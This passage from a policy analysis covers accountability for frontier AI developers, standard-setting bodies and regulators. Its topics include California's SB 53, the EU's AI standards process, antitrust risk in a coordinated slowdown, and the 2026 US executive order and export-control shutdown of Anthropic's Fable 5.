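A law that enforces published promises gives companies a reason to keep them vague, and public criticism can have the same effect. The organisers of the November statement singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company, and the British parliamentarians could accuse Google only because it had signed a pledge. A developer that has never published a framework gives critics no text to quote. Similarly, OpenAI would have less to fear from Bonta's deception claim if it had never described its safeguards.

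Anthropic's rewrite was probably not a response to California's SB 53, although it looks like one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year before February 2026, so he started before the law passed. He was worried about a pause that the company had imposed on itself. Google DeepMind and xAI also weakened parts of their frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, before the state could fine anyone for a breach. Competition and the difficulty of keeping their promises seem to have been enough to make the companies weaken them.

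Fines on the scale of SB 53's are also too small to explain much of developers' behavior. A developer that thought it had a one-in-five chance of breaking a commitment, and was sure the state would find out, would face an expected fine of at most $200,000, which is less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the cheapest outside audit.

Enforcement probably changes the kind of promises companies make. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report within six months on its own, and anyone can check whether it did, but keeping catastrophic risk acceptable depends on science that doesn't exist yet and, by its own account, on its competitors. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic gave up promises about risk and added promises about procedure, and a company that feared lawsuits would do the same. Compliance would then be easier to review, but outsiders would lose the commitments they most wanted,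 about how dangerous a model may be.

Williams and Freund prefer honesty about a company's limits to promises it won't keep. But it is hard to know in advance which promises a company won't keep. Anthropic met its target for resisting biological misuse partly because it had publicly committed to it. A company that drops every commitment it might miss will also drop some it would have met.

Developers gain much less by promising nothing if they can be held liable for their conduct. Bonta's nuisance claim would be just as strong against a developer that had made no promises, because it concerns what the agents did and what the company knew. Minimum requirements also help, since every company that signs the European Code's safety chapter has to cover the same four risks and can't lower its exposure by leaving one out.

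Enforcers can also treat a change that a company announces more leniently than a breach that it hides. OpenAI published its reading of the ambiguous sentence, so it deserves a milder response than a company that secretly skips a test. SB 53 allows for this by accepting revisions with a justification, but companies can provide the justification up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. If the law required a month's notice before any change that weakened a commitment, employees, the Trust and legislators could object while the old commitment still applied. Changes that strengthened a safeguard could take effect immediately.

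## What is asked of bodies that write safety standards?

One reason to replace some of the promises in safety frameworks with shared standards is that a developer can rewrite its own framework whenever its leaders agree to, but not a standard that belongs to somebody else. The people who write the standards then decide how thorough a test must be and how much risk is too much, so outsiders have reason to question them too.

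A standard-setting body writes technical or procedural norms for others to follow, usually without power to enforce them. It releases no models, so outsiders mostly ask it to work fairly. They want to know who may take part, who sees the drafts, how members settle disagreements, and whether anyone can read the finished standard.

### How a standard comes about

Suppose some laboratories want a common method for testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They might take the idea to the AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Both organizations' members are national standards bodies, so the laboratories would have to persuade one of those bodies to propose the project. Two-thirds of the countries voting must approve it, and a handful must promise to supply experts.

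The experts write a draft, and the committee comments on it until the members broadly agree. National bodies then have twelve weeks to comment and vote, and many of them invite comments from the public in their own countries. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO then publishes and sells the text.

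ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on important points from any significant group concerned. Unanimity isn't required, so one company that dislikes a strict biological test can't veto it, but the leading developers together could probably delay it for a long time.

In Europe, the European Commission often asks one of three recognised bodies for a standard to support a law. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) explains that CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC electrical technology and ETSI telecommunications. When a draft is ready, anyone interested can comment through the national members, which then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The process takes six years on average.

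### How a voluntary text comes to bind

A standard is not binding in itself, but customers can make it compulsory in practice by refusing to buy from suppliers without a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and a bank choosing between two suppliers might well prefer the certified one.

Governments also build standards into their rules. A World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty requires them to use international standards as a basis for regulation, but leaves them some choice over which standards to use and how (Wijkström and McDaniels, *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, 2013). In the European Union, a company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying with the part of the law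 that the standard covers. The company may prove compliance another way, but then it has to make the whole argument itself.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't specify who must be part of the consensus, so a document that developers wrote among themselves might qualify.

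Courts use standards too. In *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone. The standard was harmonised, meaning that it was written at the European Commission's request to support a law. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

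Following common practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs had them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could say the same of AI developers that had agreed on a weak test.

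### What a fair process requires

In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for developing international standards, which Weiss (2016) lists in an article for the standards body ASTM:

- openness, so that bodies from every member country can take part
- transparency, including notice of new work and time to comment on drafts
- impartiality and consensus, so that no supplier or country gets favoured treatment
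- relevance and effectiveness, so that the standard meets a real need without distorting competition
- coherence with other international standards
- the development dimension, which means helping poorer countries to take part

Weiss concludes that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the body behind it is called. The WTO's appeal judges applied this idea in a 2012 ruling on tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have used a definition of "dolphin-safe" from an agreement among several countries. The judges found that the definition was not an international standard, because other countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

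The US federal government's policy on standards describes a voluntary consensus body as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits private standards bodies, has a rule of thumb for balance that no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard.

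Without limits that keep membership balanced, the people who can afford to attend will write the rules. A large company can pay an engineer to go to meetings for three years, but a patients' group usually can't. Balance can reduce expertise, though, since few people outside the leading developers have ever tested an unreleased model. Appeals and long comment periods also take time, and tests for dangerous abilities go out of date quickly.

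### Free access and the 2024 ruling

Standards bodies sell their texts, so people have often had to pay to read rules with legal force. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this by asking the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that decision in case C-588/21 P. It built on the Irish case, reasoning that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law because a company that follows it gains a legal advantage. Under the rule of law, people must be able to read the law to know their rights and check whether others are complying. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed the commercial interest in secrecy.

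The ruling obliges the Commission to give free access to a standard when someone asks for it, a law professor told Euronews (2024). In April 2026 the court went further in a case about cigarettes, holding that people must have free access to the ISO standards that an EU directive relies on, according to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy. ISO and IEC had already sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing that it should have consulted them and treated international standards differently from European ones, according to *Case T-631/24* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025).

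Free access to standards threatens the sales income that pays for writing them. Kanevskaia discusses this problem in *Is it really all about the money?*, a case note on the 2024 ruling. If sales fall, governments or participants will have to pay more, and the participants with the most money may gain influence. In October 2026 the Commission proposed free public repositories for standards developed under EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the same proposal would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

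The 2024 ruling covers finished standards. According to a letter in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the court did not decide whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission says a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so these papers are not part of the law. But outsiders can influence a standard only while it is still a draft.

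### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission has asked it for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The request doesn't cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. Until a harmonised standard for such models exists, their makers can rely on the Code of Practice. JTC 21 is still the best available test of whether a formal process can produce AI safety rules that outsiders trust.

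In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group said AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies" and asked for the names of experts' employers and of consultants' clients.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it has no official figures on industry's share of the committee's seats. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the result depends on who answered and how they described themselves, and an "independent" may be a consultant whose clients are AI companies. The detailed results are on a platform that the public can't enter. The platform's membership list records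 which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Outsiders therefore can't establish industry's share, and it seems the Commission can't either.

The number of seats a group holds doesn't measure its influence. The Commission funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. On average, each receives between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for all its work on standards. The small-business group chairs the working group on risk management, and the consumer group has experts in every working group, while the environmental group mostly just follows the work. Seven Commission officials also attend as non-voting observers.

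The campaigners wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude AI companies and much of the necessary expertise. The Commission is right about that rule, but the committee could publish every expert's employer without excluding anyone.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the committee and reviews its standards. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

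### What the delays cost

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that by April 2025 the standards bodies had postponed this to 2026. The Commission's research centre (JRC) had already noted that the experts were struggling to agree on what the standards should cover. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

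In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up standards development. They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes heated debates over working methods and who could take part, which he thinks reflect a real tension between speed and quality.

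The first AI standard cited in the Official Journal, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). By then the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

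The committee's slow drafting also delayed the law. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* describes strong calls from industry for a delay. A company on the committee that preferred later rules had little reason to hurry, though nobody has shown that companies slowed the drafting on purpose. A law that depends on standards needs a fallback. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, but in February the Commission had no plans to do so.

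### ISO, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

ISO and IEC have an established process with national votes and appeals, but it does not guarantee a suitable standard. The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, but rejected it because the standard and the act differ fundamentally on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. The act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to a company's own goals. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that a particular model is safe to release.

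The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes its guidance for free. In July 2024 it released draft guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models, followed by a second draft in January 2025 after public comment. It has also begun writing early "zero drafts" of AI standards to give private standards bodies a head start.

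NIST decides what goes into its guidance without a vote by affected groups, and the administration can change the agency's priorities. In July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. Voters can at least punish an administration for such a decision, but they have no power over an international committee.

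Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its report on outside assessments, part of a series on safety frameworks, sorts them by function: confirming a developer's own work, testing the model by different methods, and supplying missing expertise. Confirmation includes checking whether tests met the company's internal requirements, which is close to a compliance review, and whether the evidence supports the company's safety conclusions, which is closer to an adequacy review.

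The Frontier Model Forum presents all this as a description of what members do or are considering, and says prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It also acknowledges that outsiders' results are hard to compare without technical standards. If the report is only a description, it mainly needs to be accurate. But a developer could cite it as industry consensus under SB 53, and a judge might use it to decide what a careful company does. The Forum would then be setting standards in practice, and people outside its member companies could fairly ask for a say in them.

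### Six companies writing their own rules

The signatories of the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. They have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices together, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The table compares the signatories with the other bodies.

| Body | Who takes part | Who can comment on drafts | Who decides | Access to the result |
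|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts from national bodies; funded interest groups | The public, late in the process | National members, by vote | For sale; free on request once cited in the Official Journal |
| ISO and IEC | Experts from national bodies | The public in many countries, late in the process | National members, by vote | Mostly for sale |
| NIST | Agency staff, with outside advice | Anyone | The agency | Free |
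| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Forum invites feedback on published reports | The Forum | Free |
| Accord signatories | Six companies | No provision | The six companies | No promise to publish the standards |

The signatories meet few of the usual demands. They have consensus in the narrow sense that all six signed. They also know the subject well, which helps with relevance, and may finish in months what takes a formal committee years. But the accord does not provide for outside members, public drafts or appeals. Under the American rule of thumb for safety standards, industry would normally hold at most a third of the seats, and here it holds all of them. As a chipmaker, Nvidia has slightly different interests from the other five, but it hardly represents the public.

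If others are going to rely on the standards, the companies should publish them in draft and respond to objections before an auditor uses them. The companies could reply that these are internal rules. People generally welcome a chemical company's safety manual, and nobody expects the company to invite public comment on it. That is a good answer as long as the rules matter only inside the companies. However, the external auditors will check the companies' controls, and lenient minimum standards would make it easier for those controls to pass. The accord's measures may also become law one day.

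### Do competitors need legal cover?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

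American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. A joint slowdown could look like a cartel that restricts output, since customers would wait longer for better models. But the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Public statements by several executives that slowing down would be wise are weak evidence of one, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Amodei's decision in November to delay Anthropic's next model would be lawful if the company made it alone.

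The suit does expose a real difficulty in coordinating a pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because a company that pauses alone falls behind. An agreement among rivals would solve that problem, but antitrust law treats agreements to delay products with the most suspicion. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

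Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies can probably agree without a waiver on how to test for biological risk or report a break-in, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against its harm to competition. A waiver would matter more for stricter agreements, such as a joint promise not to train models above a certain size, which would be much riskier under existing law.

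The White House's involvement protects the signatories less than they might expect. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to prop up prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

A fair process reduces a standards body's antitrust risk. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won the vote, but a plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel makers from antitrust liability. A 2004 law protects standards bodies that have open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards, and bodies that notify the government in advance face only single rather than triple damages. The law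 protects the organisation itself but not the companies on its committees, and a private group of six companies would not qualify.

An antitrust exemption would go further, and could also shelter companies that used safety as a pretext to hold back smaller rivals. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a precedent in cybersecurity from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies could give AI developers similar assurance about shared testing standards, provided the developers publish their drafts, admit outside experts to the meetings and keep prices and release dates off the agenda.

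## What is asked of regulators, and how does that differ from what is asked of developers?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could require developers to publish their drafts in return for antitrust assurances, but people can also demand openness from the agencies themselves. Both agencies are regulators, meaning public bodies with legal power to make binding rules, inspect or penalise. Regulators need legal authority for what they do, while developers are free to do anything the law doesn't forbid.

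Lawyers in most democracies would ask roughly the same things of a regulator:

- a legal mandate, meaning a statute that grants its power and limits it
- notice and comment, meaning that it publishes a proposed rule and considers objections before adopting it
- published reasons for its decisions
- equal treatment of similar cases
- judicial review, so that a court can overturn an unlawful decision
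- freedom of information, so that people can request its records
- legislative oversight, through hearings, budgets and new laws

If an agency orders a developer to withdraw a model that can break into hospital networks, a court can cancel the order if no statute gives the agency that power. If the agency publishes its reasons, hospitals learn what to defend against and the developer learns what to fix. If the agency must treat developers equally, the developer can ask why a rival's model with the same ability is still on sale.

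These demands concern how a regulator decides, and an agency could meet all of them while leaving a dangerous model on the market. They also protect developers better than bystanders. A company can usually challenge an order against it, but in 1985 the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law, so a hospital that sued the agency to have the model withdrawn would probably lose.

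### Decisions that cross borders

A regulator's decisions can affect people in other countries, who can't vote in the regulator's country and often can't use its courts. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, saw an "accountability deficit" in such decisions. They argued that bodies with power across borders should meet adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and that their decisions should be open to review. These requirements resemble those for domestic regulators, but they don't include elections.

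They sort these bodies into five kinds:

- formal international organisations, such as the United Nations Security Council
- networks of national officials, such as the Basel Committee, in which central bankers coordinate rules for banks
- national regulators whose decisions reach abroad or carry out an international regime
- hybrids of governments and private groups, such as ICANN
- private bodies that do regulatory work, such as ISO

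National regulators currently matter most for frontier AI. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges faulted the United States over its ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles to American standards, partly because it had given those countries no formal opportunity to be heard. That ruling rested on trade law, so it doesn't automatically protect foreigners who lose access to an American AI model, but they could make the same complaint.

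Kingsbury and colleagues accept that national law often sets lower standards for security agencies and central banks, but they doubt that this excuses having no standards at all. Even when the Security Council freezes the assets of suspected terrorists, it requires the country proposing a name to give some justification, at least internally, and allows a limited challenge afterwards. They also warn that orderly procedure can make an arrangement that favours powerful countries look legitimate.

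### Three regulators of frontier developers

The European AI Office, New York's new office and California's agencies all have a legal mandate, but they differ on the other demands.

| Demand | European AI Office | New York's new office | California's agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | AI Act | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | SB 53 |
| Comment before rules | Consultations on guidance; a hearing before any fine | At least 60 days for a proposed rule | Legislators, not agencies, change the main definitions |
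| Reasons | Required for binding decisions | Required with each new rule | Attorney general sets out the case in court, but need not explain a decision not to sue |
| Judicial review | EU Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | State courts | Attorney general must win in court before any penalty |
| Public access to records | EU access law, with exceptions for business secrets and investigations | State access law, with similar exceptions | Incident reports exempt; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
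| Political oversight | European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission | Legislature; annual report | Legislature; elected attorney general |

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. Companies might therefore suspect it of being harsh on American developers, while campaigners might suspect it of being soft on European ones. Publishing the reasons for its decisions would help to address both concerns.

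New York's Department of Financial Services has regulated a technical risk before. In 2016 it proposed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, then revised them after companies complained that the rules were too rigid. The final version took effect in March 2017. The new office will also need to earn trust, because the developers it oversees will pay a share of its costs.

California gives an agency the least room to abuse its power, because a judge must approve any penalty. Its weakness is that the attorney general can choose not to act. When the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, he had no duty to investigate or to explain why he took no public action.

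### Bodies that test but cannot punish

Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can give companies orders, so developers have little need for courts to protect them from either body. Outsiders ask much the same of both as they ask of METR: sound methods, independence from the companies, and freedom to publish. As government bodies, they must also answer to elected politicians and respond to information requests.

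In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April, the White House had also asked the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign, days after he started. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving the centre's role. In October, the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

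Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts more than 40 evaluations by the centre, which has roughly 30 staff and spends about a tenth of what the British institute does. He distinguishes creating a credible evaluator from giving someone legal power to act on its findings, two problems that people often merge. The government needs both, because otherwise it has to improvise a response to the evaluator's findings or issue orders that no tested finding supports.

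The case of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, shows why the two need to be joined. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, American and British government bodies both reviewed the model before its release. Another part of the American government, the Commerce Department, still forced it offline in June.

### The June order

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before release, but the White House dropped it two weeks before the signing, after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

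The signed text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials 60 days to create two things. The first is a classified benchmarking process for AI's hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

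1. ask the government whether a model is covered
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
3. work with the government to choose the partners who get it early

The order rules out mandatory licensing and, like most executive orders, creates no rights enforceable in court. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the European Union's public criteria for classifying risk. Anyone can read the European threshold of 10^25 operations and argue that it is too high or too low.

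### The letter to Anthropic

On the afternoon of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter of the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the more restricted model behind it. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company suspended everyone's access because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals.

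The dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, the former White House AI lead, says that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the tester found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and judges that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Rasser describes Amazon as a competitor, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose from a shutdown.

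Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from then on. The department can issue these letters without notice and comment, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

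The mandate was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Someone who types a question into Claude also doesn't receive the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules don't treat sharing the machine-readable version of a program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it.

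Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the letter did not meet the demand that regulators give reasons. It also did poorly on equal treatment, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government was also already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

Judicial review was also limited. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the law that normally governs court review of agencies, though a court can still consider whether an agency exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the agency had done so. Courts often dismiss such cases once the government withdraws the order, so the question could remain undecided.

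*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to the commerce secretary, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer can't tell what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

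### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it briefed invited companies on 4 August and told them it would not publish the text. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework. Without access to the text, uninvited companies could not easily decide whether to join.

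In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say that one had happened. OpenAI did say that Astra had been reviewed, and Sam Altman called the review "productive", but neither statement revealed what the reviewers had found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its request, described in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), also covered the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

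The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of what it held back, which comes to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a model

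The public therefore can't read the government's account of why it has the power to run the scheme.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying the government had asked it to. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

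Critics say those two episodes turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. Groups that are not its usual allies have raised similar objections. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that the administration seemed set to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor had.

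Ordinary licensing protects both applicants and the public. For example, a company that wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States can read the licensing criteria beforehand. If the regulator refuses a licence, the company gets reasons and can appeal to a federal court. People who live near the site can ask for a hearing. A developer under the secret framework has no published criteria and no appeal, and people at risk from its model have no way to take part.

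Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that the president would need an existing or new statute to make a licence mandatory. That statute would normally supply these protections. The administration's scheme is voluntary, so it doesn't need a statute, but it also lacks those protections.

The evidence of coercion is circumstantial. No one has published a threat against OpenAI, and a company might delay a launch because it shares the government's concern or wants its goodwill. But the administration had just shown that it could take a rival's best product off the market within hours, and OpenAI's executives would have been careless to ignore that.

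The critics mostly don't object to the government having the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress thinks Commerce's action may even have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Rasser wants a new agency with a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review when someone reports an acute threat. Its remedies would range from a patch with extra monitoring to temporary restrictions, and any emergency order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for written findings.

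### The case for secrecy

In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of customer lists that companies had submitted, and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberations.

Some of this is persuasive. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry it. Publishing a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would show spies whom to target. Officials also have a case for acting quickly, since a 60-day comment period would be far too long if a flaw in a released model could help attackers that day. One anonymous official told Politico that the controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with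 us".

None of these reasons justifies all of the government's secrecy. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials must keep some test details secret, but argues that they need not hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. For example, a government can publish a rule that covers any model able to break into well-defended networks and still keep secret which networks it uses for the test.

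The government says it can't release even part of any document. That is hard to believe about a framework it had already described to invited companies. The judge can ask to read the seven pages privately. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on the claim.

Secrecy also makes favouritism impossible to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting one party's campaign use a new model before an election while denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't check without the selection criteria and the list of partners. Otherwise, a trusted body such as a congressional committee would have to check for them.

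### The three kinds of body compared

| | Frontier developer | Standard-setting body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Ownership, and freedom to act within the law | Members' agreement, sometimes with official recognition | A statute |
| Main forums | Courts, state attorneys general, auditors, investors, the public | Members, governments that use its standards | Courts, legislators, the public |
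| What it must show | That it kept its promises and limited the danger | That affected groups could take part and it considered their views | That the law allowed the decision and evidence supported it |
| Test of conduct | Compliance and adequacy | Openness, balance and consensus | Legality, reasoned decisions and equal treatment |
| Possible sanctions | Fines, damages, court orders, lost business | Members leave; governments stop citing its standards | A court cancels the decision; legislators cut its powers or budget |

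A decision about a test threshold shows how much these demands differ. Suppose testers give each new model ten well-defended practice networks to attack without human help, and count it as dangerous if it gets into at least two. A new model has just got into three when someone proposes raising the threshold to five, because real networks have become harder to attack than the practice ones.

If the level is set in a developer's framework, the company can change it in an afternoon. Its leaders approve the change, perhaps after consulting the board, and it takes effect on publication. The model that got into three networks then no longer counts as dangerous under the company's rules and can go on sale the next day. Under SB 53, the company has 30 days to publish the change and its justification. California's attorney general can sue if the company broke the version in force or lied about the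 risk, but not merely because a level of five is too high. Anthropic's July revision of its threshold for automated research followed roughly this path.

In a standards body, a member proposes the revision, experts debate the draft, and national bodies comment and vote, which can take years. Some bodies do more than their rules require. When the Basel Committee revised its capital requirements for banks, it posted drafts online, invited comments and gave reasons for each new version, according to Kingsbury and colleagues. The old level stays in force until the vote, but a company that doesn't need to certify its model can ignore both the old level and the new one.

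Now suppose a statute lets a federal agency set the level. The agency would have to publish the proposal with its evidence, invite comments and answer the main objections. A hospital association could then sue. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained the decision. A judge could likewise ask why this agency thought real networks were safer than the practice ones. The model that got into three networks would stay subject to the stricter safeguards throughout.

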